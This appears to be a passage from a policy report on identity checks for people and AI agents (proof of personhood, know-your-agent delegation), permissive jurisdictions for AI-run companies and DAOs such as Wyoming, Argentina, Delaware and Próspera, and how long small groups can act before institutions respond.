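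Even an honest record is less reassuring if it was cheap to earn. Customers trust an old firm partly because it would lose so much by cheating them. Suppose AI agents can earn a company 2,000 good reviews by spending $2,000 on computing. A founder who receives a $50,000 advance could keep the money, abandon the name and earn another set of reviews in a few months. An honest founder can offer customers better protection by tying the company's record to a real person who can't get a second identity, which rules out starting again under a new name.

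## Proof of personhood and identity checks for AI agents

Proof of personhood is a credential that shows its holder is one unique human, ideally without showing which one. It is meant to let websites recognize and stop people who try to start again under a new name. A know-your-agent (KYA) check ties an AI agent to an accountable person or firm and to the limits of its authority, so that a business that gets an order from the agent knows who will answer for it.

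Proof of personhood and identity checks for AI agents both fit the forecast that states and incumbents will tighten their checks, but they would affect a small group very differently. A site that allows three accounts per verified person would limit twelve founders to 36 accounts, while a site that only checks who owns each agent would let them register thousands of agents.

### How a personhood credential works

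*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with two basic requirements. An issuer must give each person at most one credential, and nobody must be able to link what the holder does on different sites, even if the issuer and the sites pool their records. The system relies on the fact that AI can't pass as a person in the physical world or break modern cryptography.

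Suppose Maria wants to review a clinic on a site that accepts one review per person. She first enrols with an issuer, which needs evidence that she is real, including a step that happened offline, such as a visit to an office or the appointment where she collected her passport. The issuer also has to check that she hasn't enrolled before. It can keep a list of passport numbers already used, without recording which credential went with which passport. Maria's phone then creates a pair of matching keys, keeps one secret and sends the other to the issuer, which adds it to a list of valid keys.

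When Maria opens the review site, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This convinces the site that she has a secret key matching some entry on the issuer's list, but doesn't reveal which entry. The proof alone wouldn't stop her from writing ten reviews, because the site couldn't tell her visits from those of ten different people. Her phone therefore also computes a number called a nullifier:

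nullifier = f(secret key, name of the site)

The function f always gives the same result for the same key and site, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the result to the key. If Maria tries to post a second review, the site receives the same number again and rejects the review. A different site gets a different number, so the two sites can't tell from the numbers that they have the same visitor. A site can also limit each person to three accounts by counting how often each number has appeared, or enforce a ban on Maria by continuing to reject her number.

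Because of this privacy, the issuer doesn't know which key is Maria's, so it can't cancel the key if her phone is lost or stolen. If it replaces missing credentials anyway, anyone can get a second one by falsely reporting a theft. Adler and colleagues suggest making credentials expire quickly, so that a thief can't use one for long and an honest owner can soon get another.

They also don't want a single issuer for everyone, since it could shut people out of much of the internet. They prefer several issuers that each give a person only one credential. A site that accepts three issuers may then have to allow three accounts per person, unless the issuers serve different people, as states would if each enrolled only its own residents.

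### Eyes, passports and friends

An issuer can look for repeat enrolments in three main ways, and Adler and colleagues don't recommend one over the others.

| Basis of the credential | How the issuer looks for a second enrolment | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Compares an iris, palm or fingerprint with those already enrolled | Nearly everyone has one | The issuer handles sensitive data and must be able to trust the scanners |
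| Government documents | Checks whether anyone has already enrolled with that passport or tax number | Governments have already done the in-person checks | About 850 million people have no official identity document |
| Social networks | Looks at who vouches for the applicant | Applicants need neither documents nor scans | One person can enrol through separate circles of friends |

A person's social network is good evidence that she exists but poor evidence that she has enrolled only once. Her colleagues and her football club could each honestly vouch for a separate enrollment without knowing about the other. Systems that rely on vouching have also stayed small. Proof of Humanity, for example, had about 17,000 members in 2022. The main competition is between biometrics and government documents, each backed by a very large project.

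### World's 18 million users

World, formerly Worldcoin, is the largest biometric project. Sam Altman co-founded it, and Tools for Humanity is its main developer. People look into a metal sphere called the Orb, which scans their irises, and many have received cryptocurrency in return. World had about 6 million sign-ups in July 2024 and nearly 18 million verified people in March 2026. Growth seems to have slowed sharply since then, as World reported just over 18 million verified people in October 2026, according to The Block's *World launches World ID suite for banks* (2026). Its users are about 0.2% of the world's population.

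World also offers checks that don't need the Orb. Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics* lists three levels of assurance, with an iris scan at the top, an official document in the middle and a selfie at the bottom. A site that accepts a selfie gets much weaker evidence, because AI can produce convincing faces. Apps will pay World a fee to check that their users are human.

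Data protection regulators have repeatedly stopped the scanning. Spain halted it in March 2024. That December, the Bavarian regulator, which leads the case in the European Union, found several breaches of privacy law and ordered World to delete some iris codes. El Periódico's *World, la empresa que escanea el iris, frena su actividad en España* (2026) reports that World returned to Spain in February 2026 and paused again four days later, after a formal warning. Kenya suspended the project in 2023. According to Capital FM's *ODPC Confirms Deletion of Kenyans’ Biometric Data by Worldcoin* (2026), the Kenyan regulator confirmed in January 2026 that Tools for Humanity had deleted all the biometric data it collected there.

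Colombia went further and permanently closed World's biometric operations. The company argued that its iris codes were no longer personal data because it had encrypted them and split them across several systems. ENTER.CO's *SIC confirma el cierre de World Foundation en Colombia* reports that the regulator rejected this argument because the system could still identify people. The regulator also thought that paying people for a scan could make their consent less free. Kenya's regulator made a similar objection, according to Biometric Update's *World’s iris biometrics scans launch in one country, undone in another*. Payments helped World recruit users, so these rulings make it harder to reach the billions of people a general proof of personhood would need.

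### The EU's identity wallet

The EU has chosen to rely on government documents to prove identity. Every member state must offer at least one digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026, and certain private companies must accept the wallets a year later. Using a wallet is voluntary. Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026) explains that people and companies will be able to store official credentials on a phone and show only the part a service needs. For example, a customer could prove that she is over 18 without giving her name or date of birth.

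Few EU countries looked ready in the autumn of 2026 to launch their digital identity wallets on time. El Español's *La cartera de identidad digital europea no llegará por Navidad* (2026) reports a count by Geert Peters, a product manager at Mobile ID. He found three countries prepared to launch on time, six with a test version, 17 still working on it and one, Bulgaria, that said it would miss the deadline. Mediapool's *България и още две държави в ЕС няма да изпълнят крайния срок*, a Bulgarian article, says only Bulgaria, Germany and the Netherlands will be late. Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet deadline nears as Europe’s rollout picture remains uneven* contradicts this, reporting that Sweden plans to launch in 2028 at the earliest.

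Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a wallet, since several countries are adapting apps that people already use. A count of users would not be very informative yet for the same reason. A few weeks before the deadline, the European Commission's register listed no national wallet as certified, according to Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties*. Jon Ølnes of the identity company Signicat thought that countries might not complete all the formal requirements until late 2027.

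For now, the wallet is mainly a better way to show an identity card online, which isn't quite a proof of personhood. It can show a bank who a customer is, and a site that learns users' names can count accounts per person, but learning names gives up the anonymity that Adler and colleagues want. Biometric Update's *Germany’s EUDI Wallet push highlights Europe’s implementation gap* reports that the first German version won't support logins under a pseudonym. A study for the national consumer federation found that sites could link a user's activity across services by combining the signed credentials they receive.

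### From an agent's key to its owner

A know-your-agent check has more steps, because the agent, its instructions and its owner can each be false. Suppose Ana, one of the clinic founders, tells an agent to buy medical gloves and lets it spend up to $2,000 per order and $10,000 a month until the end of the year. The agent signs each message with its own secret key. The supplier can tell from the signature that it is dealing with the same agent as last week, but not whom the agent works for.

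Ana therefore signs a digital statement that names the agent's key and sets out what it may do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) says the other party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has given it the necessary permissions. The paper compares this to letting a calendar app read your calendar. Much of the technology already exists, and the proposal extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two common protocols for logins and permissions.

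Ana's agent may pass part of the job to other agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that cryptography can prevent authority from growing when an agent passes it on. If Ana's agent lets a helper spend $500, the helper can't raise that limit to $5,000. Total spending is harder to control. Suppose $3,000 of the month's budget is left and two helpers each place a $2,000 order at the same moment. Each order is within Ana's limit, but together they exceed the budget by $1,000. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a system that sets money aside before it approves an order, so the second order would fail.

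If something goes wrong, the supplier can't sue the agent, because an AI agent isn't a legal entity. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes "identity binding", which means verifying someone's identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. The supplier doesn't have to see Ana's name, because it could be enough that a company it trusts knows who she is and would identify her in a dispute.

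The link also has to point to the right running copy, or instance, of the model, since Ana and a fraudster may both be using the same model. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues (2024) therefore suggest giving each instance its own ID, much as each Boeing 747 has one. They think these IDs are most justified when an AI system could have a large effect on the world, for example by moving money or contacting people.

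Investigators also need a record of what the agent did. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user signs an approval that contains a hash, a short code computed from the details of the purchase. If someone changes the order, the code no longer matches. The system also returns a receipt. Ana could delete her own records, so a log is much better evidence when the supplier or payment company keeps a copy too.

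Finally, Ana must be able to withdraw her permission. This works only if the supplier checks that the permission is still valid before accepting an order. If Ana and her co-founder Ben have both authorized the same agent, it should stop working for Ana when she withdraws but may continue for Ben. One system covered in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* records each permission as a separate link and keeps a shared agent running while at least one independent link is valid.

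An agent can pass all these checks and still do harm. If Ana tells her agent to advertise doctors who don't exist, her signature will still be valid. Tracing an agent to whoever is behind it can also lead only to an anonymous company.

### Protocols, trials and laws

Companies have published several ways to identify agents, but most official work is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper to gather views on how organizations should identify and authorize agents. NIST's identity guidelines, revised in 2025, are mainly about people. The identity company Vouched says it has donated its framework to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, according to Biometric Update. A donation doesn't by itself make the framework an accepted standard.

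| Scheme | What it does | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol | Ties a user's signed approval to a particular purchase | Published protocol |
| OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol | Gives agents and shops a common way to check out | Published protocol |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Lets merchants verify an agent | Published protocol |
| Okta's Human Principal | Links an agent to a person whom World has verified | Announced as a beta |
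| World's AgentKit at Shopify | Lets an agent present its owner's proof of personhood | Test |
| EU identity wallet | Identifies people and companies | States must offer it by 24 December 2026 |

The only legal duty in the table concerns people and companies, not agents. *AI Identity*, an April 2026 review, found that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents and that no technical standard covered delegation from start to finish. Ordinary contract and fraud law can still apply to an agent's owner, but a court would have to decide who pays when the agent goes beyond its instructions.

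An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to tell how well these schemes work at scale, and mentioned cost, tampering and the difficulty of fitting them into existing systems. Company announcements don't settle the question. World says its new products for banks can guard against deepfake fraud, but at the launch it named only partners that were exploring the technology.

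### How the checks can fail

A credential proves that a person enrolled, but not that the same person is using it now. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", in which people pass a check and then hand their accounts to bots, if sites don't limit how often each credential can be used. With a limit, a group needs a new person for every few accounts, and someone who lends her only credential risks a ban for what the borrower does. This should raise the price of borrowing credentials but won't stop everyone from lending them. People who had their eyes scanned for a small payment may also be willing to lend the resulting credential for a small payment.

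Issuers can respond by checking now and then that the holder is still the person who enrolled. Matt Moynahan, whose company GetReal Security sells protection against deepfakes, criticizes World for verifying people at only one point in time. World replies that sites using its latest version can confirm that the same verified human is still present. Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it* reports both claims, and each company has a commercial interest in its own.

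A dishonest or hacked issuer could do far more damage than a few people who lend out their credentials. It could issue credentials to 100,000 people who don't exist, and sites would have trouble noticing because a good personhood system hides which credential a visitor is using. Outside auditors could check for this by comparing the number of credentials with the number of enrolments. A site that rejected all the issuer's credentials would also shut out the honest people who hold them.

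Credentials also do nothing on a site that doesn't ask for them. Peters calls this a chicken-and-egg problem for the EU wallet, because people and services each have little reason to adopt it until the other does. Some services seem ready to wait for people to get the wallet first. If only some sites check credentials, deception will probably move to those that don't, as synthetic identity fraud may have moved to other targets when lenders became harder to fool.

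People who can't enrol are the most likely to lose from strict checks. Some 850 million people have no official documents, and Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 3.3 billion lack an official digital identity for use online. Refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential, and a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. Founders who are recent immigrants may also be at a disadvantage, as they are when banks look for a long record.

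How much surveillance an identity check allows depends partly on its design. A site can ask for a full identity card when proof of age would do, or trick users into uploading one. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a national system in China that hides an agent's owner from the businesses it deals with and reveals the name only to an authority acting under due process. This protects a small group from competitors who want to know what its agents are doing. It offers little protection from the state unless the courts are willing to refuse the state's requests.

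### When headcount matters again

A limit per verified person would partly undo what AI does for small groups. If a platform allows each person ten agents, twelve founders can run 120, while a firm whose 10,000 employees all take part can run 100,000. If both sides' agents are equally good and results depend only on their number, the founders' share of the results is 12/10,012, or about 0.12%. Better AI for both sides doesn't change this share, and neither does accepting credentials from more issuers, which raises both sides' agent limits in the same proportion.

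To run 5,000 agents on that platform, the founders would need 488 more people. Paying each of them $20 a month to lend a credential would cost about $117,000 a year. Many groups could afford that, but they would again depend on hundreds of people who could refuse or ask for more.

Such a limit is hard to apply to companies. If a platform gives a firm an allowance for each employee, large firms keep their advantage. If it gives every company the same allowance, twelve founders can set up fifty companies, and the platform has to find out who owns them all. Employees might also refuse to use their personal allowance for their employer.

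Most businesses have no reason to impose a limit like this. A glove supplier will sell to 5,000 agents as long as someone pays. A limit makes sense where a site wants people to count equally, as with reviews and votes, or has something scarce to share out, such as concert tickets or free trials. Officials who seek public comments have a similar need. When the US Federal Communications Commission consulted on its internet rules in 2017, bots sent nearly 18 million comments. A licensing office that received thousands of AI-written applications and appeals could also limit how many each person may have open at once.

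The limit would therefore affect a clinic chain in only a few ways. Its agents could still order supplies, book appointments and send bills, but its twelve founders could no longer pose as a hundred satisfied patients. A group that wants to sway public opinion with thousands of fake accounts would lose most of its advantage.

### The design that companies are adopting

Businesses mostly tie agents to an owner without counting how many distinct people are behind them. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* finds that the leading vendors of agent-management systems treat "no anonymous agents" as a basic requirement. They register each agent and link it to a verified person or organization. The payment protocols also focus on whether an agent is genuine and has permission to buy. Merchants and banks need to know this, and checking it doesn't turn away paying customers.

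Per-person limits are appearing mainly where duplicates do obvious harm. Tinder has brought World's check to the United States, and some concert tours plan to use a World tool that keeps bots from buying up tickets. World's credentials could support limits on agents too, because Adler and colleagues' design lets a site see that several agents belong to one person without learning who that person is. Few businesses seem likely to choose such limits for ordinary trade, though governments might require them.

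Registration may become hard to avoid even if no law requires it. Adler and colleagues point out that when honest owners can easily verify their agents, people start to wonder why no owner will vouch for an unverified one. A lawful small group can easily verify its agents and then run as many as it can afford.

But registration also makes the group easier to stop. If 5,000 agents all trace back to Ana, a platform that suspends her can shut them all down at once, while an opponent would have to find each one if they worked under unconnected names.

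## Permissive jurisdictions for AI-run and decentralized entities

A group that faces strict checks at home can look for a haven, a jurisdiction that offers a legal form or permission that others refuse. One haven is enough for the first forecast to come true. If each of about 190 states had an independent 2% chance of allowing companies with no human in charge, the chance that at least one would allow them would be 1 − 0.98¹⁹⁰, or about 98%. A small state may also allow them for the registration fees, since most of the harm they do would fall on other countries.

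A company needs only one willing government to register, but it still depends on businesses and governments elsewhere, and a single refusal can stop it from operating. Suppose it needs a bank, a payment company, a cloud provider, an app store and permission to sell in its main market, and has an independent 80% chance of getting each. The chance of getting all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

### The legal forms on offer

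A legal form lets an organization own property and sign contracts in its own name, and it usually limits members' losses to what they put in. Several governments have extended these benefits to decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), whose members typically hold digital tokens and vote on proposals that programs on a blockchain then carry out. Two newer legal proposals cover companies run by AI.

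| Form | Status in late 2026 | What it offers | Whom it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming's DAO company | Law since 2021 | Limited liability for an organization that its members or its programs manage | Members and an agent in Wyoming |
| Marshall Islands' DAO company | Law since 2022 | Similar benefits, for businesses and nonprofits | A local agent, and proof of identity from large holders |
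| Wyoming's decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association | Law since 2024 | Limited liability without forming a company | At least 100 members |
| Argentina's automated company | Bill in the Senate | A company whose everyday work AI agents do | Under debate |
| Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company | Proposal | A company that an AI agent runs in a supervised trial | Owners and state supervisors |

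The Institute for Autonomous Companies' *Legal Personhood for Autonomous Entities* points out that Wyoming wrote its 2021 law for organizations in which people vote, not for software that runs itself. The 2024 form suits a dozen founders even less. It requires at least 100 members, and although the association may run a business, it can pay members only for their work, not out of its profits.

President Javier Milei of Argentina has gone furthest in promising companies without people. But according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), even the most autonomous structure in Argentina's bill needs a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations when it is formed. It also needs a human compliance officer where money-laundering rules apply.

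Opposition in Argentina may add to these requirements. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* reports that in August the leader of the government's Senate bloc announced changes to make identifiable people responsible. More than thirty civil society groups want senators to delete the articles on automated companies and DAOs, according to C5N's *Sociedades automatizadas y DAOs*. The country's main industrial association wants the same, according to Minuto Uno's *No hay imputación sin personas*, so incumbents can lobby against such entities even in a country whose government wants to host them.

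Milei argues that a defined legal form would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate. The legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein partly agree. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they propose an "A-corp", which people would own and AI agents would run. Agents need money and computing power whatever their goals, so a court that can seize a company's assets has some control over its agents. But the three think Argentina's bill lacks the public registers and digital keys that victims would need to find out whose agent harmed them.

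Delaware's proposal has a similar aim. Nay, the founder of Norm Ai, and Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, want AI agents to have a legal form so that courts know whom to hold responsible (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez 2026). The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* notes a conflict of interest, since Patibanda-Sanchez would run the scheme and Nay's firm is building it. Jenkins (2026) expects a bill in 2027 and reports that the law professor Ann Lipton doubts it would protect owners from liability. By contrast, a bill in the Missouri House of Representatives, *HB 1746*, would rule out legal personhood for any AI system.

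### Companies without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that Americans could already create a company with no people in it. He started from the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can write almost any rules into its operating agreement. Suppose Ana, one of the clinic founders, forms an LLC with herself as the only member, writes an agreement that requires the company to do whatever a certain AI system decides, and then resigns. If the company survives her resignation, the AI in effect controls a legal person.

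Ana's resignation is the difficult step, because many states base their LLC laws on a uniform act under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern replied that the act doesn't list this among the rules that an operating agreement can't change, so Ana could write her own rule. She could also set up two LLCs and make each the only member of the other.

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, objected in 2018 that this reading defeats the purpose of the law. The 90 days give a company time to find a new member or close, and a judge is unlikely to believe that legislators abolished the need for owners without saying so. Nay, who made an argument like Bayern's in the journal Science in 2023, says only that several states' laws do not clearly prevent such a company. Founders would take a large risk by putting valuable property into a company whose existence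 depends on an untested reading.

Most small groups have no reason to form a company without members. Twelve founders who want the profits can remain members of an ordinary LLC and let AI agents do the work. A memberless company would mainly attract people who want a project to continue after its founders leave, or who want nobody to be answerable for it.

That second use worried Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he accepted Bayern's reading and argued that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, because nobody could threaten them with prison. He also argued that such a company could move its registration whenever a jurisdiction became stricter, and that governments competing for registrations have little reason to ask who controls a company. The experiment with shell companies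 supports the last point.

LoPucki makes a strong case that governments would struggle to stop AI-run companies from existing, but a weaker case that these companies could grow large, because they would still need customers, suppliers and somewhere to keep their money.

### DAOs in other states' courts

American CryptoFed became Wyoming's first registered DAO in July 2021, but its registration meant little to federal regulators. It applied to the SEC to register two tokens, and by November the SEC had begun proceedings to block the application, alleging that it lacked required information such as audited accounts.

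Ooki DAO had no legal form. Its software let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. An American company, bZeroX, ran the software until August 2021, when its founders handed control to the DAO and told supporters that this would protect the project from regulators. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, fined the company and its two founders $250,000. It also sued the DAO for offering illegal trading and failing to check customers' identities.

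The CFTC delivered the lawsuit through the DAO's help chat and online forum. A federal judge in California ruled that the token holders who voted formed an association the CFTC could sue, though he told the CFTC to serve the two founders as well. Nobody defended the case. In June 2023 the judge fined the DAO $643,542, banned it from trading, and ordered it to shut down its website.

The case against Lido DAO posed a greater threat to members' own money. Lido lets people pool cryptocurrency and earn rewards for helping to run Ethereum. An investor who had lost money on Lido's tokens sued, and in November 2024 another federal judge in California let most of the case go ahead. If the investor's allegations were true, the judge said, Lido was a general partnership, whose partners are each personally liable for its debts. He ruled that three investment firms that had allegedly helped run Lido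 could be partners, but dismissed the claims against a fourth because the complaint didn't show that it had helped run Lido.

The Lido ruling only allowed the case to continue, but other judges have reasoned similarly. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* mentions another California case, which the Argentine government sees as a reason to create a new legal form. A registered company would probably have protected Lido's investors from this claim, so these forms have some value. But registration wouldn't have made Ooki's trading legal.

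### Próspera

Próspera, a privately run town on the Honduran island of Roatán, is a test of how long a haven can keep its promises. It began with about $120 million from investors such as Peter Thiel and Sam Altman, according to an article cited in la diaria's *Próspera*. With that much funding, its developer isn't a small group, but small companies can register there and use its rules. The rules replace much ordinary regulation with insurance, and Próspera promotes them especially to biotechnology companies.

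The idea of such zones came from the American economist Paul Romer, and Honduras changed its constitution in 2011 to allow them. The Supreme Court struck down the first law in October 2012. Two months later, Congress removed four of the judges who had opposed the law, and it passed a new version in 2013, according to Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), which is very critical of the zones. The Supreme Court upheld the new law in 2014. The developer Honduras Próspera says in its *Claimants’ Memorial on the Merits* (2025) that Honduras guaranteed the legal framework for 50 years. The developer also signed a stability agreement with the government that took effect in March 2021.

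Thirteen months later, Congress repealed the law. Xiomara Castro, who opposed the zones, had become president that January. The developer brought a claim at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, for more than $10 billion, about a third of the country's annual output. The Intercept (2024) calls it the largest of at least ten cases that investors brought against Castro's government. Honduras left ICSID in August 2024, but the case continued. The next month the Supreme Court ruled the zones unconstitutional. Diario UNO's *La ciudad privada de América Latina* explains that the judges found the zones conflicted with the constitution's rules on territory, courts and economic planning, but Próspera stayed open.

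Nasry Asfura became president in January 2026 and reversed Castro's policy. El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto tras casi dos años* reports that Honduras was due to rejoin ICSID in August. Pineda (2026) says in *Próspera*, a hostile editorial, that the government signed an agreement on 17 July recognizing the zone as a go-between with foreign investors. A subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA has agreed to work with Próspera on biotechnology, according to La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026). By its own count, Próspera has more than 500 active companies and over 1,700 residents.

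The developer has cut its claim to about $1.63 billion, and an arbitration expert quoted by El Heraldo expects a decision in 2028. Honduras disputes the tribunal's jurisdiction, as ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026) shows, so the developer may get nothing. Even if it wins, arbitrators usually award money, which wouldn't restore a tenant's licence.

Próspera has survived so far, but it had an investment treaty and could pay for a case lasting years. A twelve-person clinic inside the zone benefits from that case without paying for it, but could hardly afford one of its own. The July 2026 agreement also leaves the 2024 court ruling in place for a future government to enforce. Honduras holds about twelve presidential elections in 50 years. If each had only a 10% chance of producing a government that closed the zone, Próspera would have about a 28% chance (0.9¹²) of lasting the full 50-year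 term.

### Pressure from outside

Foreign governments can make a haven much less useful without changing its laws. A bank in a small country usually can't send dollars abroad by itself. It sends them through an account at a larger correspondent bank, often in New York, which can close the account. In 2018 the International Monetary Fund warned that the Marshall Islands' only domestic commercial bank could lose its last American correspondent. A country in that position has a strong reason to deregister a company that American officials object to.

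Blacklists add to this pressure. The European Union put the Marshall Islands on its list of uncooperative tax jurisdictions in February 2023 and removed it that October, after the country improved enforcement of its rules on companies with no real local business.

A group can avoid some banks by using stablecoins, which are digital currencies tied to a currency such as the dollar. But the stablecoin issuer Circle froze funds linked to Tornado Cash, and a 2025 US law requires issuers to be able to carry out lawful orders to freeze or seize coins. Bitcoin has no issuer that can freeze it, though its price moves a lot and most suppliers want ordinary money.

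Governments of countries with large markets can also put pressure on foreign companies through app stores. In December 2023 India's financial intelligence unit told nine offshore cryptocurrency exchanges that they were operating in India without registering. Apple removed their apps from its Indian store the next month, and Google followed. Binance, one of the nine, had long claimed to have no headquarters, but in 2024 it registered and paid a fine of about $2.25 million.

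Cloud companies can close accounts too. A group that avoids them by running an open-weight model itself has to import advanced chips, and the United States controls their export.

### What a haven can shelter

A purely digital business has the best chance of surviving, because it can move its records and software overnight and has few assets for an opponent to seize. If it is blocked in countries that account for 60% of its sales, it can try to continue with the other 40%. A clinic depends on a building, staff and imported drugs, and losing any of them can close it.

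| Activity | Who can stop it | How long a haven might shelter it |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing free software | Almost nobody, once people have copied it | Indefinitely, though police can still arrest the authors |
| Selling an online service for cryptocurrency | App stores, cloud companies, stablecoin issuers | Possibly years, if it stays small |
| Lending to people abroad | Banks, app stores, borrowers' courts | Until a large market objects |
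| Treating patients who travel to the haven | The haven's government, suppliers, insurers | Until politics in the haven changes |
| Running clinics where patients live | Local regulators | Not at all |

These durations are rough judgements. Unlike the software seller, the lender hands over its money first and must collect it later. If a borrower's home courts won't enforce loans from lenders not licensed there, a licence from the haven does little to help the lender collect the debt.

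Medical travel also works only for expensive treatments. A patient may spend $1,500 on flights and a hotel for a $25,000 gene therapy that doctors at home can't offer, but not for a $100 blood test. So the founders could open one unusual clinic in Próspera, but not the forty ordinary ones they planned.

Competition between large states could give havens more protection. Other governments can threaten the Marshall Islands with a blacklist, but few could bear the economic losses from cutting off American companies, and more than a million businesses are registered in Delaware. A large state can also defend a haven in another country. Inside Climate News' *In Honduras, Libertarians and Legal Claims Threaten to Bankrupt a Nation* reports that the State Department warned that Castro's policies could discourage foreign investment, and that many people took the warning as support for Próspera.

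But large states protect such entities when it suits their own interests. American officials sued Ooki DAO while American investors were using a treaty to defend Próspera, and Delaware wants to supervise its AI-run companies closely. A dozen founders have little to offer a government that is competing for data centres and large employers. If Delaware does create a useful new kind of company, large companies such as Amazon will be able to set one up too.

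## How long small groups can act before institutions respond

A group does not need a permanent haven if it finishes what it is building before anyone stops it. Its window opens when it gets access to a new capability and closes when a response takes effect, such as a law, a platform's ban or a bank's new check. The window matters only if the group can use it to gain something that remains afterwards, such as a licence, savings or customers who would protest if the business were shut down.

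### The length of the window

Suppose a leading AI company releases a model with a new ability in month 0. A group gets access in month A, and a response takes effect in month R:

length of the window = R − A

Suppose a group gets access in month 4 and a law takes effect in month 30. The group has 26 months, which is enough to build a business that takes 18. If a platform it depends on bans the activity in month 6, it has only 2 months. A group that needs both the platform and the state's permission also has 2 months, because either one can stop it. It can get more time only by finding another platform.

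A response can be ready some time before it takes effect. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which an open-weight model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked backwards from fixes that developers had written but users had not yet received.

### How soon small groups get access

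For ordinary work, A is usually zero, because anyone can rent a new model on the day it goes on sale. The wait is longer if a developer reserves its best model for selected customers or blocks what the group wants to do, such as hacking. The group may then have to wait for an open-weight model to catch up.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Mozilla, which advocates for open models, estimated a gap of 4.4 months from data on how long a task each model can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

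*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures, measuring each open model's lag from the release of the first closed model that scored as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it became available to download on 4 November 2026. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind at its release. Earlier open models were 71 to 130 days behind, so the lag did not shrink steadily in these examples.

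The lag seems somewhat longer for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open models on 70 short tasks and on multi-step simulated attacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave a lag of 6 to 7 months in *The Epoch Brief*. They used different tests, so their estimate doesn't show that the lag has grown again.

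The real wait may be longer than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Many groups also lack the hardware for the best open models. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 AI chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scores about 10 points below the leader on the index Mozilla used.

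If A were eight months instead of four, the group in the example would still have 22 months before the law took effect. But the platform's ban would come before the group had access, leaving it no time to act. The exact lag therefore matters much more when a platform can act quickly than when the only threat is a slow law.

Falling prices also make AI capabilities affordable for small groups. *Les modèles à poids ouverts chinois n'accusent désormais plus que 4,4 mois*, a French article on Mozilla's report, says the price of using a model as good as GPT-4 fell from $20 to about $0.40 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in 36 months. The cost of a job that needs a billion tokens would have fallen from $20,000 to about $400.

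### How soon a response takes effect

Institutions have taken from a few days to five years to respond to the current generation of AI. The times in the table are measured from the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a rough starting point because some responses concern other tools.

| Response | Took or takes effect | Time after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow bans answers written with ChatGPT | December 2022 | 5 days |
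| Amazon limits how many e-books an author can publish a day | September 2023 | 10 months |
| US ruling on robocalls with AI voices | February 2024 | 14 months |
| Illinois bans AI therapy | August 2025 | 32 months |
| Illinois regulates AI in hiring | January 2026 | 37 months |
| New York regulates the largest AI developers | January 2027 | 49 months |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | December 2027 | 60 months |

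The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in August 2024. The law treats some uses as high-risk, including the use of AI to assess borrowers' creditworthiness. The duties for these uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, according to National Law Review. A lender that adopted AI when ChatGPT came out will have had five years before these duties apply, though other lending laws applied throughout.

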